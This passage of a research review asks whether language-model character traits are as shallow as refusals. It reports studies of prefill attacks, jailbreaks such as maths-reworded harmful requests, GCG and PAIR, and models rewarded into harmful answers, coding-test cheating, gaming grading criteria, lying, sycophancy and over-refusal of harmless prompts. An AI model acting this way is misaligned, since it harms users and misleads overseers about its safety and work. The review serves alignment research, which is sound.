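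Each of these figures comes from 20 cases. The warm persona produced one more agreement than no persona, and the curious one three more. Even the rise to 50% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Zhang and colleagues note that all five ordinary personas raised Nova's rate, which they say would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time. That calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but they all share a baseline. If all six conditions had the same true rate, the baseline would be the lowest about one time in six. The study is also too small to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, since a rise of 11 points would be about two cases in 20.

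### What shallowness would mean for each trait

If warmth were concentrated in the opening tokens, a reply would begin with a sympathetic sentence and then turn neutral. The supportive replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied only partly fit this pattern, because the models returned to encouragement later.

For candour, a low KL after the verdict would not be a defect, because the verdict largely determines what the later sentences say. Shallowness would be worrying if the model gave an honest verdict when writing on its own but defended a dishonest one that someone else had started. Only a recovery test would reveal this.

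Shallow curiosity would probably show up as a stock question at the end of every reply, such as "What do you think?" A measurement of token depth alone would count this as deep because it comes late in the reply. Developers can train against such repetitive habits. Zhan and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for empathy and for using different supportive moves from one turn to the next, and cut its repetition by 26%.

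A single conclusion about "character" would have to cover all of these cases, and the warmth experiment shows how much they can differ within one model. The same two passes through the training data made the models' replies warmer and the models more likely to agree with a mistaken user, but left their refusals about the same.

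## Do the remedies for shallow refusal work for character, and does character survive further training?

If traits are shallow in the way refusals are, the training that deepened refusals should deepen traits too, and later training should remove them as quickly as it removes refusals. Researchers have tested parts of these predictions on values and rules, but hardly at all on tone.

### Teaching a model to return to a trait

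Qi and colleagues removed much of the prefill weakness by training a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent for a trait, which would be training on replies that start out of character and then return to character. The introspection stage used by Maiya and colleagues did not supply such examples.

One of the constitutions that Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) wrote for gpt-oss-20b in *It's Just a Small Weapon* asks the model to correct "its own earlier errors as soon as it notices them", which fairly describes recovery for candour. But their instructions for generating training questions ruled out any earlier assistant turn, so the model had no earlier reply to correct.

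A model trained to recover from a cold opening could do so abruptly or gradually. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks whether they should have noticed the illness sooner, and the reply begins, "Most owners miss the early signs. It's a common mistake." An abrupt recovery would continue, "I'm so sorry. You must miss him terribly." A gradual one might continue, "Dogs hide pain well, and a vet could have missed it too," and then turn to the loss. The gradual version sounds more like a single speaker because the kinder sentence builds on the cold ones.

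The training examples would determine whether a model learned to turn from cold to warm abruptly or gradually. Joining a warm reply onto a cold opening at an arbitrary point, as Qi and colleagues did with refusals, would teach an abrupt turn. To teach a gradual turn, a person or a larger model would have to read each cold opening before writing its continuation.

Joined examples have another likely weakness. The first few tokens after the join are the least predictable, so supervised training changes them most. The model might therefore learn a stock phrase for changing course, such as "But I'm sorry", and the recovery would then be only a few tokens deep.

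The ten-sentence model of persistence gives a rough idea of how strong the training would need to be. At a persistence of 0.9, a warm sentence follows a cold one 5% of the time, and only about 37% of replies that open coldly ever turn warm. If training raised that 5% to 30%, about 96% would turn, after about three cold sentences on average. At 90%, most would turn at the next sentence.

For candour, an abrupt correction is probably right. If a reply has begun by telling the novelist that a weak chapter is ready, the model should take it back at once, even if that sounds awkward. Correction is harder to apply to curiosity, because a reply that hasn't asked a question yet hasn't made a mistake to correct.

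A developer would also need examples where the model should not recover. Someone who prefills the first line of a villain's letter wants the rest to be just as cold. Refusal training has fewer such cases, because people rarely have a good reason to want the rest of a harmful answer.

### Writing the persona into pretraining

Another approach is to install the character before alignment tuning starts. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) took a corpus of 500 billion tokens and had a language model comment on about 10% of the documents. These were every document a classifier rated as harmful, plus a random sample of harmless ones with the same number of tokens. In each comment, called a reflection, the model judges the preceding text in the first person against a written constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens and add only 0.55% to the corpus.

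A reflection starts at a random point in its document, after a marker that later opens the assistant's turn in conversation. In a harmful document, this looks a lot like a recovery example because the persona begins to speak in the middle of the harmful text. But Minder and colleagues did not train the model to predict the marker, so the model learned what the persona writes after the marker but not when to interrupt. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' insertion of a new assistant header into a harmful answer.

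They trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The first had the reflections throughout pretraining, the second only in the final stage (midtraining), and the third in both. The fourth had no reflections, and the fifth had no reflections and also learned nothing from the harmful documents. The first two versions trained on the same set of tokens, so they differ only in when the reflections came. All five then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the persona's voice.

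The timing of the reflections mattered for values but not for jailbreaks:

- On multiple-choice questions about the constitution, the models with reflections from the start did best. On the harder questions, early reflections beat midtraining reflections by about 14 percentage points.
- On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, early reflections beat midtraining ones by 19 points and no reflections by 18. In a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the pretraining data, these gaps were only about 4 and 2 points.
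- All three versions with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the two without, and midtraining alone did as well as early reflections or slightly better.

The early-reflection models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. In a typical dilemma, an AI must choose between disclosing fabricated results in a drug trial and hiding them to keep a life-saving drug available. This tests a kind of candour, but not how the model would word the report.

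Minder and colleagues describe these values as deep, but their measurements do not test token depth. Small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely, so the researchers scored a single choice, using the probabilities the model gave to each answer option, instead of a written reply. The eight jailbreak benchmarks do use written replies, but none of them starts the reply for the model.

Minder and colleagues use "deep" to mean hard to remove, and they have better evidence for depth in that sense. Changing the marker before the assistant's turn, or removing the activation direction that produces refusals, broke refusal behaviour in all the models. Changing the marker hardly affected values. Removing the refusal direction lowered the early-reflection models' scores on both value tests, but they were still the most aligned. This second comparison is somewhat biased against refusals,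 since the procedure was designed to eliminate them.

After models were fine-tuned on 60,000 harmless chemistry examples, direct harmful requests succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2%. Early reflections did not clearly prevent this. Scores on values also fell, but the early-reflection models kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples restored both refusals and scores on values.

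Pretraining's advantage on moral dilemmas largely disappeared when the post-training conversations used ordinary replies instead of replies in the persona's voice. Minder and colleagues call the link between persona and assistant "persona binding". To check that something carried over from pretraining, they removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution. The early-reflection model still cited the missing articles 21% as often as before, while the model without reflections never cited them.

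For warmth, the closest equivalent would be to have a kind narrator comment on a tenth of the corpus. In tests on the smaller model, training with third-person reflections gave little better results on the constitution questions than training with no reflections. This suggests that the training text has to show the character speaking, not just report the character's judgements. It is an open question whether a manner of speaking would take hold as these values did.

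### Personality statements that improve refusal

A third line of work instead trains personality to improve refusal. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth et al., 2026) uses 66 short statements from a public collection of personality-test items. The main version of the method uses only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and trains the model to reply, "I do not agree with this statement." The statements cover agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and none describes a harmful request.

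The training is adversarial, but the attack is on the model's activations and not on its prompt. An inner search looks for the small change $\delta$ to the activations that pushes the model hardest towards agreeing with the bad statement. An outer step then updates the weights so that the model disagrees anyway. Written as one objective, with $f$ for the layers below the change, $g$ for those above it and $y$ for the desired reply, this is

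$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\ y\big)$$

The procedure takes minutes on one GPU. The usual version of this defence uses 4,947 harmful prompts, and 165,297 harmless ones to repair the damage to the model's general ability.

On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of harmful requests fell to nearly zero, both for direct requests and for five kinds of jailbreak. Mistral-7B starts out much less safe, but after only eight training steps its rate fell from 79% to 33% on direct requests, from 78% to 3% on an optimised attack called GCG, and from 73% to 25% on PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request. On Llama-3-8B, the method roughly matched the usual defence against jailbreaks but did somewhat worse on direct requests.

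A model can also score well on such tests by refusing everything, so Merzouk and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original Qwen model refused 53% of them, their version 66%, and the model with the usual defence 99%.

They also worried that the system prompt used in training could have taught refusal directly, because it included a sentence allowing the model to decline any question that conflicted with its values by saying "I'm sorry, I cannot comply with that request". When they removed that sentence and trained again, direct harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time, which they consider within the normal variation between runs.

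That control rules out one alternative explanation but not another. Every training reply in the main version is the same sentence, and it begins "I do not", much as a refusal does. The model may have learned only to produce a stock negative opening under pressure, which would also be shallow alignment. A version trained only on desirable statements, with the reply "I agree with this statement", also reached low attack rates, which counts against this explanation. But that version lost more of its general ability, and a less capable model may fail to write a harmful answer for that reason alone.

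In other controls, the link to personality looks weaker than the method's name implies. Versions trained on statements about art and sociability, on randomly shuffled replies, and even on the reverse of each desired reply could all eventually reach low attack rates, but with a severe loss of general ability. At the same attack rate, the main version scored at least 19% higher on a short knowledge test than any variant, so the content of the statements seems to matter more for preserving ability than for blocking attacks.

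Merzouk and colleagues say the next step is to compare the direction their training strengthens with the direction that produces refusals. They did not try prefills or test whether the model became more agreeable in conversation. Their result is some evidence that traits and refusals share mechanisms inside the model, but it doesn't show that either extends past the opening of a reply.

### Rewarding the model for breaking its character

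In the opposite experiment, a model first learns a character and is then rewarded for violating it. Khursheed and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, the only model they tested. Their constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. They included the last two because those preferences are easy to measure and the original model doesn't have them.

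Character training began with 25 million tokens of synthetic documents about the model's constitution, followed by about 5,000 example answers and then 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a judge checked the model's answers against the constitution. By the end, the model almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

Next, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems, while still penalising it for answering the same requests when they were worded plainly. Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of held-out reworded requests, and the character-trained models did so less often. The table gives the rates after this training. In the rows marked "constitution", a judge kept rewarding the model for following its constitution on the other prompts.

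| Model | Reward on the other prompts | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | Helpfulness | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | Helpfulness | 60% | 85–91% |
| Original gpt-oss-20b | Constitution | 67% | Not run |
| Character-trained | Constitution | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training slowed the change but did not prevent it. The rule against harm doesn't explain the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule gave harmful answers 59% of the time after 60 steps, about the same as the others.

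Character training did change the models' reasoning. In 92% of the cases where they gave a harmful answer, the character-trained models first argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34%. The constitution evidently still affected the character-trained models' reasoning, even when it did not prevent a harmful answer. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that after long harmful prefills, the model still represented the harm but no longer acted on it.

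Khursheed and colleagues also tried to restore the character by starting the model's private reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution. As a control, they used a sentence that only restated the problem. The outcomes differed for 677 of 3,458 requests, and in 524 of those the model refused with the constitution sentence but answered with the control. This is a net increase in refusals of about 11 percentage points, but most of the harmful behaviour remained. For this model, starting in character was not enough to keep the rest of the reply in character.

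The other experiment rewarded models for passing coding tests by cheating. On held-out tasks that no honest solution can pass, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. One character-trained version reached 52% and another 13%, but repeated runs varied so much that the difference between the two may mean little. Also rewarding good answers to questions about the constitution did not reduce cheating on the coding tasks.

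More of the character survived outside the rewarded behaviour. After the coding experiment, the character-trained models still gamed the stated grading criteria in ordinary writing tasks about half as often as the original model. After the harmful-request training, lying under pressure rose in the original model but barely rose in the character-trained ones. The cheese preference mostly held, though it fell to 46% in one run.

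The preference for America held up less well, weakening even without a reward that opposed it. After 50 training steps of ordinary bug-fixing, with tests the models could not tamper with, two character-trained models chose the American option 59.5% and 77% of the time. Lying also rose a little, from about 18% to between 23% and 25%. So a trait can fade during unrelated training, as refusals did after the chemistry lessons in Minder and colleagues' experiment.

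Khursheed and colleagues don't explain why one preference outlasted the other. The cheese rule may be easier to keep because it is a fixed list of twelve names, while favouring America takes a judgement in each new case. If so, warmth would be closer to the more fragile preference for America. But in both tests the model chose between options, so it could pass them without any change in its manner.

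### Does refusal give way faster than character?

Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals in six gradient steps, while the character-trained gpt-oss-20b took between 60 and 120 steps to match the original model's rate of harmful answers. This difference doesn't show that character is ten or twenty times as durable, because the training methods differed. Qi and colleagues trained directly on 100 harmful answers, whereas Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which depends on the model producing an answer worth rewarding. They sampled 1,024 replies at every step, or about 61,000 over 60 steps, and rewarded many of them for refusing. The models, the harmful requests and the thresholds for counting an answer as harmful also differed.

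The original gpt-oss-20b is the better comparison, because it had safety training but no character training and went through the same reinforcement learning. It reached 82% by the time the character-trained models reached 60%. The delay is modest, and because it appeared even without the harm rule, it may not reflect any particular trait.

Supervised training on opposing examples is closer to what Qi and colleagues did. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had read documents about their intended values before learning from examples of good behaviour. Replacing some of those examples with answers that violated the values raised Qwen2.5-32B's misalignment score from 0.06 with no such answers to 0.31 when they made up 2% of the examples, and to 0.67 at 20%. Models that had read the documents did better than those that hadn't at every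 proportion, but they were much less robust than the method's developers had reported. Baines and colleagues had to rebuild the training pipeline and the opposing examples themselves, which may explain some of the gap.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits across several domains. It resisted prompts steering it towards harm better than a comparable model without that training, but could still be steered towards beneficial behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues say the same work also showed better resistance to harmful fine-tuning. They suggest that character tends to persist when later training does not reward its opposite, though the decline in the preference for America in their own results is an exception.

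## How could the token depth of a trait be measured directly?

The experiments on further training scored finished replies or choices between options, so they can't show where in a reply a trait sits. The KL curve from the refusal studies could show this if computed for a character-trained model. A short search of preprints and the web in October 2026 turned up no such curve, though one may exist. The nearest is from Qi, Qiu and colleagues. It falls after the early tokens, but it is for a model trained on general preferences between replies, not on a character. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far an identity in the prompt shifts a model's next-token probabilities, but only at the first token of the reply.

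The models for a direct test already exist, and most of the work would go into choosing fair comparisons.

### Which models to compare

Maiya and colleagues released the added weights, called adapters, for all eleven personas on three small models, though access to the misaligned persona is restricted. The obvious choices for testing are the loving persona for warmth and the flourishing persona, which tells hard truths, for candour. None of the eleven is mainly curious, so a test of curiosity would need a newly trained model.

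The reference model should be the instruction-tuned assistant that character training started from. Comparing with the base model, as the refusal studies did, would include everything else that alignment tuning changed. Those changes are largest at the start of a reply, so the curve would fall steeply even if character training had not changed the opening.

*Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, the replication that found personas fading in emails, used two released versions of each persona, one trained with distillation alone and one with distillation followed by introspection. The two versions might have different curves, because Maiya and colleagues describe a per-token KL penalty only for distillation.

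### A control with no persona

Almost any fine-tuning can change the first tokens, so the test also needs a control model that went through the same training with a constitution describing no particular character. Two projects have trained such controls, and in both the control training itself had effects.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) used a modified version of Maiya and colleagues' method to train adapters that raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits. It also trained a control adapter, using a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five. The control still changed how often Llama 3.1 8B apologised after a user wrongly objected to its answer, and the change was almost as large as with the high-agreeableness adapter.

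The other project, *Personality in weight space*, is an unsigned, unreviewed website, so its figures need some caution. It reports that 134 trait adapters for Qwen3.5-4B all shared a common direction in their weights after introspection training. Five control adapters with no persona lined up with that direction 78% as closely as the trait adapters did. Adding the direction to the original model made it answer in the first person instead of writing formatted advice addressed to "you".

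That matters for a KL curve because formatting often starts at the first token. On the project's test prompts, 92% of the original model's replies used markdown, compared with 37% of the finished personas' replies. Without a control, a switch from a heading to the word "I" could look like a shallow persona.

A control may also have traits of its own. For each of the five controls, the most similar of the 134 trait adapters was "unemotional". Measuring a warm model's distance from a slightly cold control would exaggerate the effect of warmth training. It is safer to measure both the warm model and the control against the original assistant and plot the two curves together.

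### Three sets of replies

The test needs three sets of replies to the same prompts: the character-trained model's own, neutral ones from the original assistant, and ones that show the opposite trait.

On neutral replies, the per-token KL divergences add up to a whole-reply total only if the original assistant is the first distribution in the formula. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses the model that wrote the text as the first distribution. This gives correct totals, but to compare the shapes of the three curves, researchers should also compute the KL in one fixed direction on all the texts. They could also plot the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which positions with extreme values distort less.

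Text showing the opposite of candour is easy to get, since the released sycophantic model flatters users and excuses their mistakes. Maiya and colleagues released no cold persona to contrast with the loving one. Researchers could tell the original assistant to be curt, or try reversing the loving adapter by multiplying its weights by −1. *Persona Cartography* found that reversing an adapter this way had much the same effect as training one for the opposite trait. Reversal might not work for the loving persona, so a judge model or human readers should confirm that the replies are cold.

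*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares a model's predictions for the same text in the assistant's, user's and system's roles. It removes control tokens, such as turn markers, before computing KL divergence, then takes the median over positions. Neither step would suit measuring a trait. If training changed only 5 of 300 positions, the median would hardly move. Removing the end-of-turn marker would hide whether the model tends to stop or ask one more question, which is where curiosity may show.

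That study's ordinary-word control is worth copying, though. It changes one word in a sentence that introduces the text, such as "hospital's" to "school's", and measures how much the predictions change. Making the same swap in a user's prompt would help researchers judge whether 0.02 nats per token is a lot.

Replies also vary in length. For the total, a reply should count as zero at every position after it ends. For the average change per token, each position should include only the replies that reach it, or the curve would fall just because some replies are short.

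### Three possible results

The table gives the results to expect from a warm model if training mainly changed the opening, shifted every token's scores by the same amounts, or taught the model to respond to the tone of the text so far.

| What training changed | KL on its own replies | KL on neutral replies | KL on cold replies | Tone after a cold prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening | High for a few tokens, then near zero | The same | The same | As cold as the original assistant's |
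| Every token, by a constant shift | Low and roughly level | Low and roughly level | Lower, but above zero | A little warmer than the original's |
| The response to earlier text | Low after the opening | Raised after flat sentences | High, mostly where sentences begin | Returns to warmth |

A constant shift, which Beckmann and Butlin describe as permanent steering, would not give a perfectly flat KL curve. Suppose training raises the score of a warm word by 0.5 at every position. If the original assistant gives that word a probability of 0.3, the probability rises to 0.41 and the KL is about 0.029 nats. If the original probability is 0.01, the same shift gives a KL of only about 0.0017 nats. Warm words are unlikely in cold text, so the KL should be lower there even though training shifts the score by the same amount.

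The last row assumes that the model learned to correct a cold tone. It could instead have learned to be warm only while the text so far is warm. The KL would then stay high on the model's own replies but fade on cold replies as the cold text accumulates, and the model would not recover from a cold prefill. Both patterns depend on earlier text, so the curve on cold replies matters most for telling them apart.

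A high KL late in a cold reply would not prove recovery, because it could be the side effect of shared weights that Young predicts. The prefill test is needed to distinguish the two.

A level curve also doesn't show how the trait reaches the later tokens. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at the assistant header with those from before fine-tuning, and a similar step would work here. Researchers would replace the activations while the model processes the prompt, then recompute the KL curve. If the late part of the curve dropped, the trait in later sentences would depend on something the model had computed before its first word.

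The curve could also help separate shallow changes from simple ones. *Persona Cartography* found that its adapters still changed traits strongly when reduced to rank 1, the simplest form an adapter can take. If a rank-1 adapter for warmth gave a flat curve, the change would be simple but not shallow.

### An invented example

In an invented example, three character-trained models each write replies of exactly 300 tokens. In the first, training changed the opening, so the KL is 1.15 nats at each of the first five tokens and 0.001 at the other 295. In the second, the KL is 0.02 nats at every token. The third has the same KL values as the first, but the five large ones fall at random positions that differ from reply to reply.

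| Where the change falls | Total KL per reply | Share in the first five tokens | Share in the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the opening | 6.0 nats | 95% | 95% |
| Evenly over the reply | 6.0 nats | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| At scattered tokens | 6.0 nats | 1.7% on average | 95% |

All three models have moved equally far from the original assistant. On a plot scaled to fit the 1.15-nat opening, the evenly changed model would look almost unchanged because its line would sit below 2% of the axis height.

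Averaged over many replies, the third model's curve is 0.02 nats at every position, the same as the second's, so the average hides the scattered changes. Computing the share of each reply's total that falls in its five largest positions, and then averaging those shares, distinguishes the two models. *Sparse but Critical* found scattered changes like these in reasoning models, and a warm model that returns to encouragement every few sentences might well produce them too.

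The heights of the KL curves are less informative than the shares. Nadaf notes that, for small weight changes, the KL from the untouched model is approximately quadratic, so doubling a change in the same direction gives about four times the KL. A heavily trained persona will therefore have a taller curve than a lightly trained one, even if training affected the same positions in both.

### What the peaks contain

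A peak in the KL divergence between two models shows that their predictions differ at that position, but the difference may have nothing to do with warmth. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched for the positions where two models differed most, dividing the KL by the models' combined uncertainty so that positions where both models' uncertainty was high would not dominate. It then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at each peak. Its two printed examples were both differences in formatting. In one, a model marked displayed maths with double dollar signs where the other used single ones, and in the other, one model used headings where the other used bold text. The method did not find more interesting differences in behaviour than the other methods the paper tried.

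Character training changes formatting a good deal, so its largest KL values may also fall on formatting tokens. Researchers could address this by sorting the tokens before averaging. *Features as Rewards* averaged KL separately over tokens in supported and unsupported entities in a model's factual answers. For warmth, a judge who had not seen the KL values could mark which sentences validate a feeling, encourage the user or soften bad news, and the researchers could compare those sentences with plain advice at similar positions. If the KL were no higher in the marked sentences, most of the change would probably be something other than warmth.

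### Prefilling a reply and scoring the rest

For the recovery test, researchers would start the reply with 0, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 tokens of text showing the opposite trait and let the model continue. The character-trained model, the control and the original assistant should all continue the same openings.

The score must cover only what the model wrote, because a judge who reads the cold opening will mark the whole reply down. Many cuts will fall mid-sentence, and the model has no real chance to change its tone while finishing a cold sentence, so scoring should start with the first new sentence. It should cover the same number of sentences each time.

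A judge that rates the warmth of each sentence from 0 to 100 would suit this measurement better than Maiya and colleagues' classifier, if the judge's ratings agree with those of human readers. The classifier is a poor fit because it was trained on complete replies and has no category for an ordinary assistant.

Recovery can then be defined by comparing the trained model with the original assistant, with and without a prefill. Suppose, again with invented scores, that the trained model averages 80 and the original assistant 60 without a prefill. If both average 30 after 50 cold tokens, the effect of training has not survived the cold opening. If the trained model averages 50 and the original 30, training still adds 20 points, but the trained model has not recovered, since it is 30 points colder than usual. If the trained model returns to 80 while the original stays at 30, the trained model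 has recovered.

A model may also fail to recover because text usually keeps one tone, so following two curt sentences with a third may simply be coherent writing. This is harder to rule out for traits than for refusals, because a model should stop a harmful answer however smoothly it reads, while a curt answer about a printer setting may be fine. The test should therefore use prompts where warmth clearly matters, such as a message about a bereavement, and cold openings that a kind person might regret halfway through.

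### Models that detect a foreign opening

The prefill test also assumes that the model treats the opening as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rephrasings. Then they inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, into the start of its answer, or into the conversation as an earlier answer. Afterwards they asked the model whether all the text attributed to it was its own.

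Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own untampered text. With stronger prompting, detection of tampered reasoning rose to 95%. Four of the eight models, including the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing.

Across all models and conditions, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). When the inserted text was the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but went along with it in 28% of cases, and returned to its own preference without flagging anything in 12%. When the inserted text was reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted it 48.6% of the time overall.

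Detection and resistance also responded to different cues. When another model rephrased the inserted text in its own style, the odds of detection rose by a factor of about 5 to 23 in the three Claude models, but resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended on whether the text argued against the model's preference. This is somewhat reassuring for a recovery test, because detecting a foreign style does not seem to make a model resist the text more.

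With warmth, however, style and preference are hard to separate. A cold opening differs in style from a warm model's usual text, and the model would also have to resist that same coldness. Wang and colleagues could rewrite an argument for blockbuster games in another voice without changing the argument, but rewriting a cold sentence in a warm voice would remove its coldness.

Researchers can at least reduce the problem. They can have the character-trained model write the cold openings itself, under a prompt asking for curtness, so that the openings contain fewer signs of another author. They can also insert warm openings written by another model to test whether foreign text alone changes the continuation. If they then ask each model whether it wrote the opening, they can compare recovery in the cases it flagged with recovery in the rest. Wang and colleagues found that models almost never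 mention an insertion unprompted, so a continuation that doesn't mention it is no evidence that the model failed to detect it.

The small open models that Maiya and colleagues trained are probably a good place to start. They allow the KL measurement, which closed models don't, and they probably wouldn't notice a prefill, since the open-weight models in Wang and colleagues' study detected almost no insertions. If a model like Opus 4.5 returns to warmth after a cold prefill, it might be recovering, or it might be reacting to text it could tell it had not written.
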